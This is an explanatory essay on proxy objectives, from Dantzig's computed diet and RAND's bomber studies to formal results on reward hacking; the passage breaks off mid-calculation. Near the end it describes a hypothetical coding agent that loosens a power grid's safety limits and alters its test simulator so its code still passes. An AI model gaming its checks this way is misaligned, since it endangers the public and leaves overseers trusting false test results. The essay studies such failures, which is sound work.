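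The district kept the routing algorithm, which gave families less to fight over than the start times did. The algorithm helped cut the bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, and the district used it again the following year. K-12 Dive reports that after the district tabled the start times, the MIT team kept working with it on transport, in a city where some schools draw students from 20 zip codes.

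## The stated objective and the intended outcome

Boston's planners could have weighed every family's interests fairly and still produced a bad timetable if their score left out something families cared about, such as after-school activities. The score would then be a proxy, a stated objective that stands in for the intended one without fully matching it. Nearly all stated objectives are proxies to some degree, and many do no harm.

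The ice cream van shows when the mismatch starts to matter. Its planner counts only minutes and gives the back road −42, while the firm, which also cares about the melted load, would give it −62. This error of 20 points costs nothing while the main road takes 40 minutes, because both scores put the main road first. Suppose roadworks then slow the main road to 43 minutes. The planner switches to the back road, since −42 is better than −43, and the firm gets an alternative worth −62 to it when it could have had one worth −43. With V for the intended objective:

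loss = V(best permitted alternative) − V(alternative chosen)

Here the loss is −43 − (−62), or 19 points. If the intended objective only ranks the alternatives, we can determine only whether the author would have preferred another permitted one. Errors in a stated objective cause harm only when a misjudged alternative comes out on top, so one error can do great damage while thousands of others do none.

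### Four ways to get a bad plan

A loss shows that the planner chose badly, but not why. If the van is late because it took a slow road, at least four faults could have sent it there.

| Fault | Why the van took the slow road | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | The score counts kilometres, and the slow road is the shortest | The trip goes as predicted and has the best score, but the dispatcher would choose another road |
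| Wrong model or data | The map omits a level crossing | The trip takes longer than the planner predicted |
| Failed search | The program stopped before it tried the fast road | A longer search finds a road with a better score |
| Learned substitute | The widest road was always the fastest in training, so the system learned to take wide roads | The system keeps passing over roads that score better, even with more time to search |

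These faults need different repairs. If a level crossing is missing from the map, changing the objective's weights will not add it. A planner that minimises distance when it should minimise something else needs a different objective, even if its map is accurate. More computing time fixes a failed search, but it can make the plan worse when the objective is wrong, because the planner gets better at finding plans that the objective wrongly favours. A missing constraint counts here as a wrong objective, since a constraint works like part of the objective.

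Only a trained system can learn a substitute for its stated objective. A route finder that scores each road uses the stated objective every time it chooses. When a developer trains a system, they instead use the objective to grade its behaviour, and adjust the system until the grades are good. Afterwards the system acts on whatever rule the adjustments left in it. If the widest road in a town is always the fastest, "take the widest road" and "take the fastest road" earn identical grades, so the developer can't tell from the grades which rule the system has learned. When a system learns the wrong rule this way, AI researchers call it goal misgeneralisation.

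The faults can also occur together, so finding one doesn't rule out the others.

### Dantzig's computed diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that advised the US Air Force, when his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to use linear programming to choose his meals. He thought the trouble with a diet was hunger, so this time he set out to maximise the feeling of being full rather than to save money. He had no direct measure of fullness, and after much thought he settled on the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. He put data on more than 500 foods onto punched cards for RAND's IBM 701 computer.

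With xᵢ for the amount of food i, wᵢ for its weight per unit, hᵢ for the weight of the water in that unit and cᵢ for its calories, the problem was roughly:

maximise Σ (wᵢ − hᵢ) · xᵢ

subject to Σ cᵢ · xᵢ ≤ 1,500, and enough of each nutrient

The first menu was odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so the full weight of every gallon counted towards fullness. This was a data error. Real vinegar is nearly all water and would have scored very little, so the vinegar is no evidence against the objective. (A diet of 1,500 calories has room for 500 gallons only at three calories a gallon or less, so the calorie figure was probably wrong too.)

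Data can mislead a planner even when nobody has made a mistake. In his work on the cheapest diet, Stigler pointed out that 100 grams of apple may contain from 2.0 to 20.8 units of vitamin C, depending on the variety, so a single figure for "apple" will be badly wrong for some apples.

Dantzig dealt with the vinegar by deciding that it wasn't a food. This removed it from the list of alternatives but didn't correct the error for any other food whose water content was missing from the table.

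The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig stirred four into a cup of hot water for breakfast and spat it out because it was pure brine. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor said none was necessary because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The people who wrote the requirements had relied on readers to limit salt themselves, but the computer used only the information on the cards.

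This time the error was in the stated problem, which had no limit on salt, rather than in the data. In *Ends and Means in Planning*, the political scientist Edward Banfield (1959) distinguishes the active part of an end, which the planner is trying to bring about, from the contextual part, which the planner is not pursuing but would be sorry to lose. His example is a man who burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar. For Dantzig, feeling full on 1,500 calories was the active part, and his health was the contextual part, which he had left out.

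The salt also shows a weakness in the score. Salt has weight and contains no water, so it counted towards fullness, although nobody feels full after eating it. A limit on salt would have made the menu safer, but adding salt up to that limit would still have raised the score. Dantzig instead allowed himself at most three bouillon cubes a day, but any other salty food could still have taken their place.

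With the cubes limited, the next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Bran is at least filling, so the proxy was partly right, but every extra ounce added the same amount to the score, even though a person's appetite runs out. Dantzig's wife, Anne, doubted that he would make it to the hospital after eating that much. She offered to buy finely milled bran and let him have no more than a couple of cupfuls a day, and he added an upper limit on bran to the model.

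The next menu was almost the same, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. Dantzig thought this was because the two foods were similar in nutritional content. The limit on bran had freed part of the calorie allowance, and the program filled it with the next-best source of dry weight.

Nothing in the account suggests that the search failed, and a better search would not have made any of Dantzig's four menus edible. Stigler's hand-calculated diet is a better example of a failed search.

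Anne then ended the experiment. She had found some good ideas in the menus, used them in a diet of her own, and put her husband on it. He lost 22 pounds. The computer was useful as a source of alternatives once someone who knew the diet's purpose chose among them.

Dantzig published the story about forty years later and meant it to be funny, so the exact amounts may be inaccurate. The explanations for the menus are more reliable because each follows from how he set up the problem.

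### The criterion problem

Ray Fulkerson, a colleague at RAND, had asked Dantzig whether he was crazy. Fulkerson said that analysts solved models to produce schedules for other people to follow, not for themselves. Dantzig could find the faults in his model by trying the diet himself, but an analyst who plans for an air force or a company can't test a model this way.

RAND's economists called the difficulty of choosing a stated objective "the criterion problem". A criterion is the test an analyst uses to decide which alternative is best. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, charged that analysts usually solved the problem by taking "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". If several sprang to mind, they tried them all and compromised among the results, or left the compromise to a commander. Hitch thought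 this made much of their mathematics pointless, because an analyst who calculates correctly with the wrong criterion still answers the wrong question.

Another RAND economist, Roland McKean, took up the argument in a lecture, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953). He starts with the efficiency of a steam engine, which engineers define as useful output divided by input. Without the word "useful", every engine would be 100 per cent efficient, because all the energy that goes in comes out in some form. Efficiency therefore means nothing until somebody decides which output is wanted.

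McKean describes a criterion as a practical substitute for what the analyst would like to maximise. His example is a manufacturer of industrial machinery choosing how to deliver parts to its customers. Ideally, the manufacturer would compare how each delivery system affects its total profits. In practice, it might look for the cheapest way to deliver a given volume of parts and ignore how that choice affects the cost of delivering everything else.

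He gives three reasons why such an analysis is always incomplete. First, nobody can consider every alternative. A firm that compares railways with its own trucks may overlook air freight, and in principle everything else the firm could buy with the money is also an alternative. Second, the analyst can allow for only a few of the events outside the firm's control. A new plant or a sudden rise in sales on the West Coast could reverse the answer. Third, the criterion is always imperfect. Even "maximise profits" is an incomplete instruction, because one policy may bring in more money next year, another more in five years, and a third more on average but with a risk of ruin. The analyst can't determine which of these policies maximises profits until the managers say how they feel about risk and delay.

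According to McKean, even careful analysts will leave out some alternatives, mispredict some outcomes and use a criterion that differs from what they want. He concludes that nobody can show that incomplete optimisation generally leads in the right direction, and that it may sometimes do worse than flipping a coin.

He illustrates a bad criterion with a story about a motorcycle policeman outside Chicago who kept catching the same speeding motorist. The motorist had his car modified to reach 120 miles an hour, and the next time the policeman began to close in, the motorist accelerated out of sight. The policeman was later found unconscious beside his smashed motorcycle. He had judged his own speed by the car's, so when the car pulled away he thought his motorcycle had stopped, and he got off to see what was wrong.

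McKean's diagnosis is that the policeman used the wrong criterion, which was how fast the gap between the two vehicles was changing. But the policeman also falsely believed that he was standing still, and getting off a stationary motorcycle is sensible. By the distinctions in the table above, that false belief is a wrong model. His objective, to find out why the motorcycle had stopped, would have been a good one if it had stopped. McKean, an economist, mistook a wrong model for a wrong criterion even while lecturing on bad criteria.

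A few years later Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, suggested that analysts were so casual about criteria because choosing one involves value judgements, which they did not regard as science. Some let the customer choose. Others ran the computer on every measure they could think of and took something like a majority vote. Hitch relies on his own experience and does not count how many studies did this. As the head of a group of economists, he also had an interest in directing attention to the part of the work that economists did.

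Hitch considers whether to judge a screen of warships that protects a convoy by the chance that no submarine gets through. That criterion favours keeping all the ships in harbour. If the analyst rules that out, the next answer is a very dense screen. But dense screens use up warships, so fewer convoys can sail and less cargo crosses the ocean, even though the screens were meant to help move cargo. Hitch concludes that a low-level criterion has to agree with the higher-level purpose, and he warns against any criterion that needs one constraint after another to prevent absurd results.

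Dantzig's measure of fullness fails this test. The test is not conclusive, because some preferences really are limits. A sensible diet would cap salt, for example, whatever the objective. But when each new constraint rules out only the last absurd answer, the analyst should suspect that the objective is wrong. Researchers have since proved results about what happens to things an objective leaves out.

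### RAND's bomber study

During the Second World War, analysts usually received a definite objective along with a problem such as how many ships to put in a convoy. *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) explains that when analysts began to plan whole weapons systems five to fifteen years ahead, they sometimes had no definite objective and had to decide for themselves what people would want the system to do.

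RAND's attempt to choose the Air Force's next bomber shows how hard it was to define "best". *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, a report by the Washington defence research institute CSBA, describes the work, which began in 1946. Edwin Paxson, who led it from 1947, believed that a rigorous mathematical science of warfare was within reach. His group tried to write equations for everything from wing design to the stress on bomber crews, and each answer uncovered further complications. In 1949 RAND's management pressed him for a result, and he narrowed the problem to which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in an initial atomic strike on the Soviet Union, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed budget to buy and run a bomber force for four years.

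The report that followed, in March 1950, covered no fewer than 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber. Paxson's team ranked them by three ratios:

- damage per unit of a fixed cost, regardless of losses
- damage per pound of aircraft lost
- damage per aircrew lost

All three favoured a turboprop bomber, a propeller aircraft that was cheaper than a jet. The first two pointed to a design weighing about 107,000 pounds and the third to one of about 170,000.

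This agreement offered little reassurance, because all three ratios counted only the damage from a single strike. A bomber that came home ready to fly again got no credit for its later missions. The team also left out other ways of using the force, such as a limited strike to make Moscow halt an invasion, or an attack on Soviet nuclear forces. Comparing more combinations could not have corrected these omissions, because the same incomplete formulas scored every combination.

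Some of the faults were in the predictions. The team assumed that military budgets would stay small and that the American stockpile would still contain only atomic bombs in 1960, but the first production hydrogen bomb entered service in 1955. Paxson and a colleague used game theory to model duels between bombers and fighters. They calculated that a fighter in a good position would shoot down the bomber 60% of the time, but the figure from the war was 2%.

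The Air Force rejected the recommendation. It was already committed to jets: it had ordered 87 B-47s in November 1948 and settled on an all-jet design for the B-52 a month earlier. General George Kenney, at the Air University, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff in June 1950 to protest against the "budget" bombers. His staff argued that jets would be more efficient if more money were available, and that a study of repeated strikes would probably favour them too. North Korea invaded the South that month. President Truman had proposed $14.3 billion for defence in the 1950 fiscal year, and the Defense Department's budget for 1951 came to more than $47 billion.

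The staff's objection about repeated strikes concerns the objective, and Paxson's team could have answered it in 1949 by giving surviving aircraft a value. The staff's objection about money instead concerns a forecast, which was reasonable until a war made it outdated.

CSBA concludes that the Air Force was right, and points out that B-52s are still flying. Their long service shows that the jet was a good aircraft, but not that it was better than the turboprop, which nobody built for comparison. The Soviet Union's own turboprop bomber, the Tu-95, has also stayed in service since the 1950s. Nor was the Air Force a neutral judge, since it had already placed its orders. In fairness to Paxson, CSBA adds that wartime analysts could see within weeks whether their advice worked, whereas he was recommending aircraft that the Air Force would have to keep for ten or fifteen years.

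In January 1951 Armen Alchian and five other RAND researchers responded to such studies in *What Is the Best System?*, an internal memorandum. They argued that identifying the best weapons system required a "Social Utility function" that weighed everything the nation would gain and lose, and that nobody had one or knew how to derive one. Analysts would have to use partial criteria, and choosing those required judgement. They also argued that maximising a ratio of one physical quantity to another would normally select a wasteful system, because sparing one scarce resource usually means using up others, and repeatedly doubling an input rarely keeps doubling the output.

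McKean later added a simpler objection to ratios. If one system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another destroys 200 for $50 billion, the first has the better ratio, 10 targets per billion dollars against 4. But it might merely invite a war and then lose it.

This objection applies to Paxson's two loss ratios but not to his cost ratio. He fixed the budget, so the force that does the most damage per dollar also does the most damage overall. But when targets destroyed are divided by aircrews lost, a force that destroys 5 targets and loses one aircrew scores 5, while a force that destroys 100 targets and loses 25 aircrews scores only 4.

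RAND staff members Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis* that systems analysis, as then practised, might do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft. Outside RAND, however, its reputation had grown. The Air Force turned down Paxson's bomber but quickly adopted his method, and many of its officers valued the apparent rigour of such studies when competing with the Navy for money.

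### Wiener's warning about machines

Dantzig read each menu before following it, and the Air Force read Paxson's report before buying anything, so in both cases a person compared the plan with what he wanted before acting on it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was concerned with cases where nobody would have time to make that comparison.

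*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also describes a machine that learns when to launch weapons. Nobody can train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival.

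Wiener compares such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In Banfield's terms, the money was the active end and the son's life was a contextual end.

In the well-known part of the article, Wiener warns that we had better be sure that the purpose in the machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". People often quote this warning without its conditions. It applies to machines that we cannot effectively interfere with once they have started, because they act so fast and so irrevocably that we lack the information to step in. If a machine is slower, a mistaken purpose is a nuisance that somebody can correct. An off switch alone does not make this possible, because the operator also has to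 know in time that something is wrong. The owner of the bottle factory could have stopped it on any day of those six months, but did not know in time that there was a reason to.

Wiener doesn't distinguish between a wrong objective and wrong beliefs about the world. The bottle factory may have the wrong objective, because its program counts bottles instead of sales, but the owner might have written the same program after a bad forecast of demand. The war game could fail because its scoring rules are wrong or because its assumptions about the enemy are wrong.

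He comes close to describing a learned substitute. The checkers programs of the time learned by adjusting the weights they gave to factors such as the number and mobility of their pieces, to match the record of won and lost games. After 10 to 20 hours of training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. But they were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent, because they used one strategy throughout, and it suited a crowded board better than a nearly empty one. The stated objective, winning, was correct, but the programs acted on learned weights that became a poor substitute for it once most of the pieces were gone.

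This fault did little harm in checkers, where anybody can see who won. Wiener expected the general difficulty to grow as machines learned more of their strategy themselves, because their designers would understand less about how the machines reached their conclusions and the purpose of their moves.

### Whether there is an intended objective to begin with

The warning to put the right purpose into a machine assumes that somebody has one. Dantzig plainly had part of one. He had never thought about bouillon cubes, but he knew without any analysis that 200 a day was wrong. An intended objective, defined as the ranking its author would endorse on seeing the outcomes, need not exist in anyone's mind beforehand. The author only has to be able to judge the outcomes when they appear.

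Some planners can't say exactly what they are trying to achieve. Banfield and a colleague studied the Chicago Housing Authority, which they knew to be one of the best-run housing agencies in the United States, and expected it to compare alternatives in a roughly rational way. They found that its commissioners had never asked themselves exactly what they were trying to accomplish, and the law was too general to help. The commissioners were trying to add as many homes for poorer tenants as they could, and also trying not to deepen racial segregation. These aims conflicted, and nothing determined which should give way, or by how much.

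Banfield believed the authority would have destroyed itself if it had tried to settle the question, because vague aims held its members together. He concedes that the authority may have been a rather extreme case. But many public bodies combine people who disagree, and such a body may have no single ranking for a stated objective to match.

In other cases the objective emerges from the work. Hitch (1960), in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies*, argued that analysts have to clarify and define the objectives themselves and cannot expect an outside authority to supply them. RAND's most admired study of the 1950s began in 1951, when the Air Force asked where to put its overseas bomber bases. The question seemed routine, a matter of terrain, climate and building costs. As Albert Wohlstetter's team worked on it, they realized that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the bombers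 on the ground, so they judged each arrangement largely by whether enough bombers would survive to strike back.

According to CSBA, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* compared four basing schemes and did not look for an exact optimum, whereas Paxson's earlier study had compared 400,000 combinations. The Air Force accepted its main recommendation, to keep the bombers in the United States and use overseas bases only for refuelling. The change also saved a billion dollars in planned construction.

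Wohlstetter's team seems to have discovered what the Air Force already wanted rather than persuaded it to want something new, since any air force would rather keep its bombers than lose them. Discovery describes the Chicago case less well. The commissioners would all have rejected some plans, such as one that housed nobody, and a score that favoured such a plan would have been wrong. But they disagreed about how much segregation to accept for another thousand flats, so there was no shared answer against which to judge a score. If the authority had still told a planner to maximise the number of flats, it would have ended up with a policy on segregation that no commissioner had chosen.

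## What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

A plan can still affect something its objective leaves out, as with segregation in Chicago. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) went further in *Of myths and moonshine*, writing that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

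A planner gives no weight to anything missing from its score, so it will give up any amount of an omitted good for even a tiny gain in the score. It stops only at a physical limit or when further changes no longer improve the score. This is why Dantzig's menu included 200 bouillon cubes.

Russell's "often" is an important qualification. A planner that minimises a van's journey time will leave the van's colour alone, because repainting it saves no time. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, argues that extreme values are likely when a system maximises or minimises something, but less obviously so when its variables need only take plausible values. A heating system that may keep a room anywhere between 18 and 22 degrees has little reason to do anything unusual. But holding a quantity as steady as possible can also be dangerous, as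 the post's title indicates. A system that has to keep the room at exactly 20 degrees can gain a little by sealing one more window.

Uncertainty protects an omitted variable only when pushing that variable too far might lower the score. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only if the system has perfect information about its environment, which it never has. Uncertainty does make a good planner careful, but mainly about its own score. If traffic is uncertain, the van's planner will allow extra minutes, but it will do nothing for the ice cream unless melted ice cream somehow delays the van.

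An objective may also omit things that matter to people other than the user. An essay on the politics blog Duck of Minerva describes an assistant that fetches medicine from a pharmacy. It should pay, wait its turn and obey traffic laws, even though all of these slow the errand down. The essay complains that AI researchers who talk about human values usually mean the user's preferences. An objective could match those preferences perfectly and still ignore the other people in the queue.

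### Two goods that share ten units

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of Russell's claim in a model. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as possible.

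A small example shows the mechanism. Two goods, x and y, share 10 units of some resource:

x + y ≤ 10

true utility = ln x + ln y

proxy = ln x

The natural logarithm, ln, of a good's quantity rises more and more slowly as the good becomes plentiful and falls without limit as the good runs out. The world starts with 3 units of each good and 4 idle units. Suppose the planner wastes nothing and uses the idle units first.

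| x | y | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.95 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

At first the planner turns the idle units into x, and the person gains. Once those units run out, the planner can get more x only by converting y. At (9, 1) the person is as well off as at the start, because 9 × 1 equals 3 × 3. The last step in the table raises the proxy by less than 0.01 and lowers true utility by 2.29. Anyone who watched only the proxy would have seen it improve the whole way. The planner never reaches the best division, 5 units of each, which has a utility of 3.22.

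Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the planner settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the planner could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so it would not yet have settled. They call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad.

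Their main theorem identifies when it has to be bad. With C(s) ≤ 0 as the resource constraint on a state of the world s, and U as true utility, the condition is that for every level of utility u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. Roughly, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or unacceptable. When this holds, then for any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that fully maximising any incomplete proxy brings the person down to that level or below it. When it fails, some incomplete proxy and some path for the robot escape the result. (Strictly, the theorem needs a utility that is defined for all numbers, which ln is not. A floor for y just above zero gives the same behaviour.)

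They also give conditions that are easier to check, based on each attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in the attribute divided by the resources that increase uses. The theorem applies if every attribute's sensitivity falls steadily towards zero as the attribute grows, utility and resource use are both simple sums over the attributes, and each extra unit of an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources. In the example, the sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y. At (7, 3), a little more y is worth just over twice as much to the person as the same amount of x, and at (9.9, 0.1) it is worth 99 times as much, but the planner keeps trading y for x one for one.

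### Changing the assumptions

The disaster in the last row depends on several assumptions, and changing any one of them can remove it.

If x and y use different resources, the planner can't convert y into x, so it stops at (7, 3) and the person keeps the whole gain. Goods plausibly compete for money, land and attention, but many side effects of a plan don't free up anything the planner can use.

A floor also limits the damage. If a law reserves 2 units for y, the planner ends at (8, 2), where utility is 2.77, still higher than at the start. With a floor of 1, utility ends where it started. The theorem shows that some floor is low enough to allow a given amount of harm, but it doesn't show that the actual floor is that low.

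How much the person loses depends mostly on the shape of the utility function. If true utility is x + y, the planner reduces y to zero and the person loses nothing, because 10 units of x are as good as any other mixture. If it is √x + √y, the planner also ends at (10, 0), where utility is 3.16, compared with 3.46 at the start and 4.47 at best. The loss is real but hardly catastrophic. Utility collapses in the table only because it is logarithmic there, which makes y something people can't do without, like drinking water.

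Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If the proxy is the sum of those two, the system ends with 7.07 of each and no diversity or well-being, for a true utility of 14.1. The best possible is 20, with 5 of each attribute. If a platform started with 7 each of diversity and well-being and 1 each of revenue and engagement quality, its true utility would first rise from 16, then fall to 14.1. The example therefore supports the claim that over-optimizing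 a proxy can leave people worse off than they started, but it doesn't show unlimited harm, because the attributes can't fall below zero in these formulas.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a weaker result that needs fewer assumptions. It treats the true reward for a language model as the training reward plus a missing term. If the missing term matters enough to make another policy better under the true reward, the policy that is best for the training reward is suboptimal. It may be only slightly worse than the best policy, or it may be ruinous.

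Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go much further. They write that when a proxy omits relevant features, optimisation gives up arbitrarily large amounts of those features for arbitrarily small gains in the proxy, and they regard severe failure as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The bottom row of the table fits that description, but the versions with a floor or with square roots don't. Their claim about the default depends on how a proxy's errors are distributed, and it uses results proved only for particular families of distributions. They accept that nobody can tell in advance which case applies. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the worst case is the usual one.

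Adding the missing attribute to the score may not solve the problem either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), an agent runs a restaurant and has accurate data on both things it is trained to care about, the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. For some ways of trading off meals against satisfaction, the plan with the highest score gives up satisfaction entirely. Similarly, a planner that maximises 0.51x + 0.49y will put all ten units into x, even though y has almost as much weight. To keep some of each, the proxy must also reflect that a good becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer.

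Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two repairs. The first holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, so the planner stops at (7, 3) with a utility of 3.04. But this requires a list of every omitted attribute, and a person who could write that list could have put them all in the objective. The second repair is to keep revising the proxy. At (7, 3) the person sees that y has become the scarcer good and switches the proxy to ln y. The planner moves units back, and the person turns it off at (5, 5). This requires someone to check before much has changed, and a planner that neither obstructs the revision nor wastes anything. A wasteful planner might destroy a great deal of y for a trace of x, and the best guarantee available would then be a gain of zero, from switching it off immediately.

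### Proxies that reverse a comparison

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a particular kind of world. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked a more general question: when can a planner improve its score and make the true result worse? They call a proxy and a true reward function hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

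where J is the expected total reward. In other words, the proxy prefers one policy and the true reward prefers the other. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a planner that raises its score can never lower the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has a true value of 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. It sometimes scores one plan above another of equal true value, but it never scores a worse plan above a better one.

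Ignoring differences in importance can be harmless or harmful. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy scores a clean attic and bedroom higher than a clean kitchen, even though together they are worth only 2.5. The designer can't tell which case applies without knowing what the kitchen is worth.

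The proxy that ignores the kitchen was unhackable when the robot either cleaned a room or didn't, but it becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random. A policy that cleans the attic half of the time and does nothing else scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

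Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens, with two exceptions, whenever every policy is available, including randomised ones. They describe each policy by how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A reward function multiplies each of these counts by a fixed number and adds up the results, so its value rises fastest in one fixed direction in the space of counts. If that direction is even slightly different for the proxy and the true reward, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The planner can take that step because every policy is available. The exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, such as the true reward doubled, and cases in which one of the two gives every policy the same value.

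It doesn't help to limit the planner to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies with almost no randomness, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy in every direction.

When the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' counts must not all lie on one line, which the original proof had used without stating. The guarantee is of little practical use to a designer, because the proof finds the proxy by starting from the true reward and tilting it until two policies tie, and someone who can write down the true reward doesn't need a proxy.

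*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the analysis to planners with the right objective but wrong predictions. Even with a perfect objective, a wrong model can reverse the ranking of two policies, just as a wrong reward can. This is again essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large enough, and here restricting the planner to a finite set doesn't guarantee an exception.

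### Why a hackable proxy may do no harm

Other researchers sometimes overstate the theorem. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes it as a proof that hacking is impossible only when the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value, which would make every non-trivial proxy exploitable. This description omits proxies that are equivalent to the true reward and the exception for finite sets. The abstract by Skalse and colleagues makes the first omission easy to repeat, because it leaves out equivalent proxies too.

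The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists somewhere among the policies. It doesn't show that a planner will ever move from the better policy of the pair to the worse one, so it is a more serious mistake to conclude that every proxy will be hacked. In the example with ten units, ln x is a hackable proxy for ln x + ln y, yet a planner that goes from (3, 3) to (7, 3) and stops has increased both.

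The definition also includes harmless reversals. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing robot could in principle do far more good by solving climate change, but would earn no reward for it because the proxy counts only dishes. This makes the proxy hackable under the definition, but a robot learning to wash dishes won't stumble on a solution to climate change. A reversal is dangerous only when the policy that scores higher on the proxy is bad and the search can find it.

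Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments from 2022 in which Pan and two co-authors built flawed proxies by hand and trained systems on them, which led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. A flawed proxy of that kind will almost always be hackable by the strict definition, so no one could have predicted from the definition alone which five would fail. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem supports the claim about hackability, but whether optimisation is safe depends on how far the planner searches and what it finds. Their advice to validate a trained policy before using it is sound either way.

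In practice, a developer deciding whether to replace a trusted reference policy may need to rule out only one reversal, where the new policy scores higher but is actually worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward isn't hackable on a set of just two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired reward. So if the new policy scores higher than the reference under the repaired reward, it can't be worse under the true reward. The result doesn't cover comparisons with any other policy.

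### How much information a safe objective needs

The definition of hackability treats a reversal that loses a single point the same as one that destroys a city. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about what the designer wants in order to prevent catastrophic reversals. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about.

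Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between two baselines. The first is the performance of an agent that acts without knowing anything about its surroundings or about what people want. Such an agent will usually achieve nothing. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, and the world stays about as good as it was. The second baseline is the performance of a very capable agent that fully maximises an objective unrelated to what people want. This agent may rearrange the world in ways that destroy most of its value.

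Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Both scores are excellent, but the grid is at risk of a huge blackout. The designer could rule out this plan after seeing it, but the researchers argue that there are too many others like it to rule out in advance.

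Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must carry:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, q)

| Term | Meaning | Trial value |
|---|---|---|
| I(r*; r̂) | Bits of information that the stated objective r̂ carries about the intended objective r* | To be found |
| V† | The safety threshold, below which average true value counts as catastrophic | 0.5 |
| q | The baseline: the average true value from fully maximising the best objective that anyone could pick without knowing what the designer wants, plus half its standard deviation | 0.001 |
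| D(V†, q) | The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far a probability of V† is from a probability of q | 3.98 |
| p | Attainability: the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest | 1 in a million |

The divergence for these values is

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) = 4.48 − 0.50 = 3.98 bits

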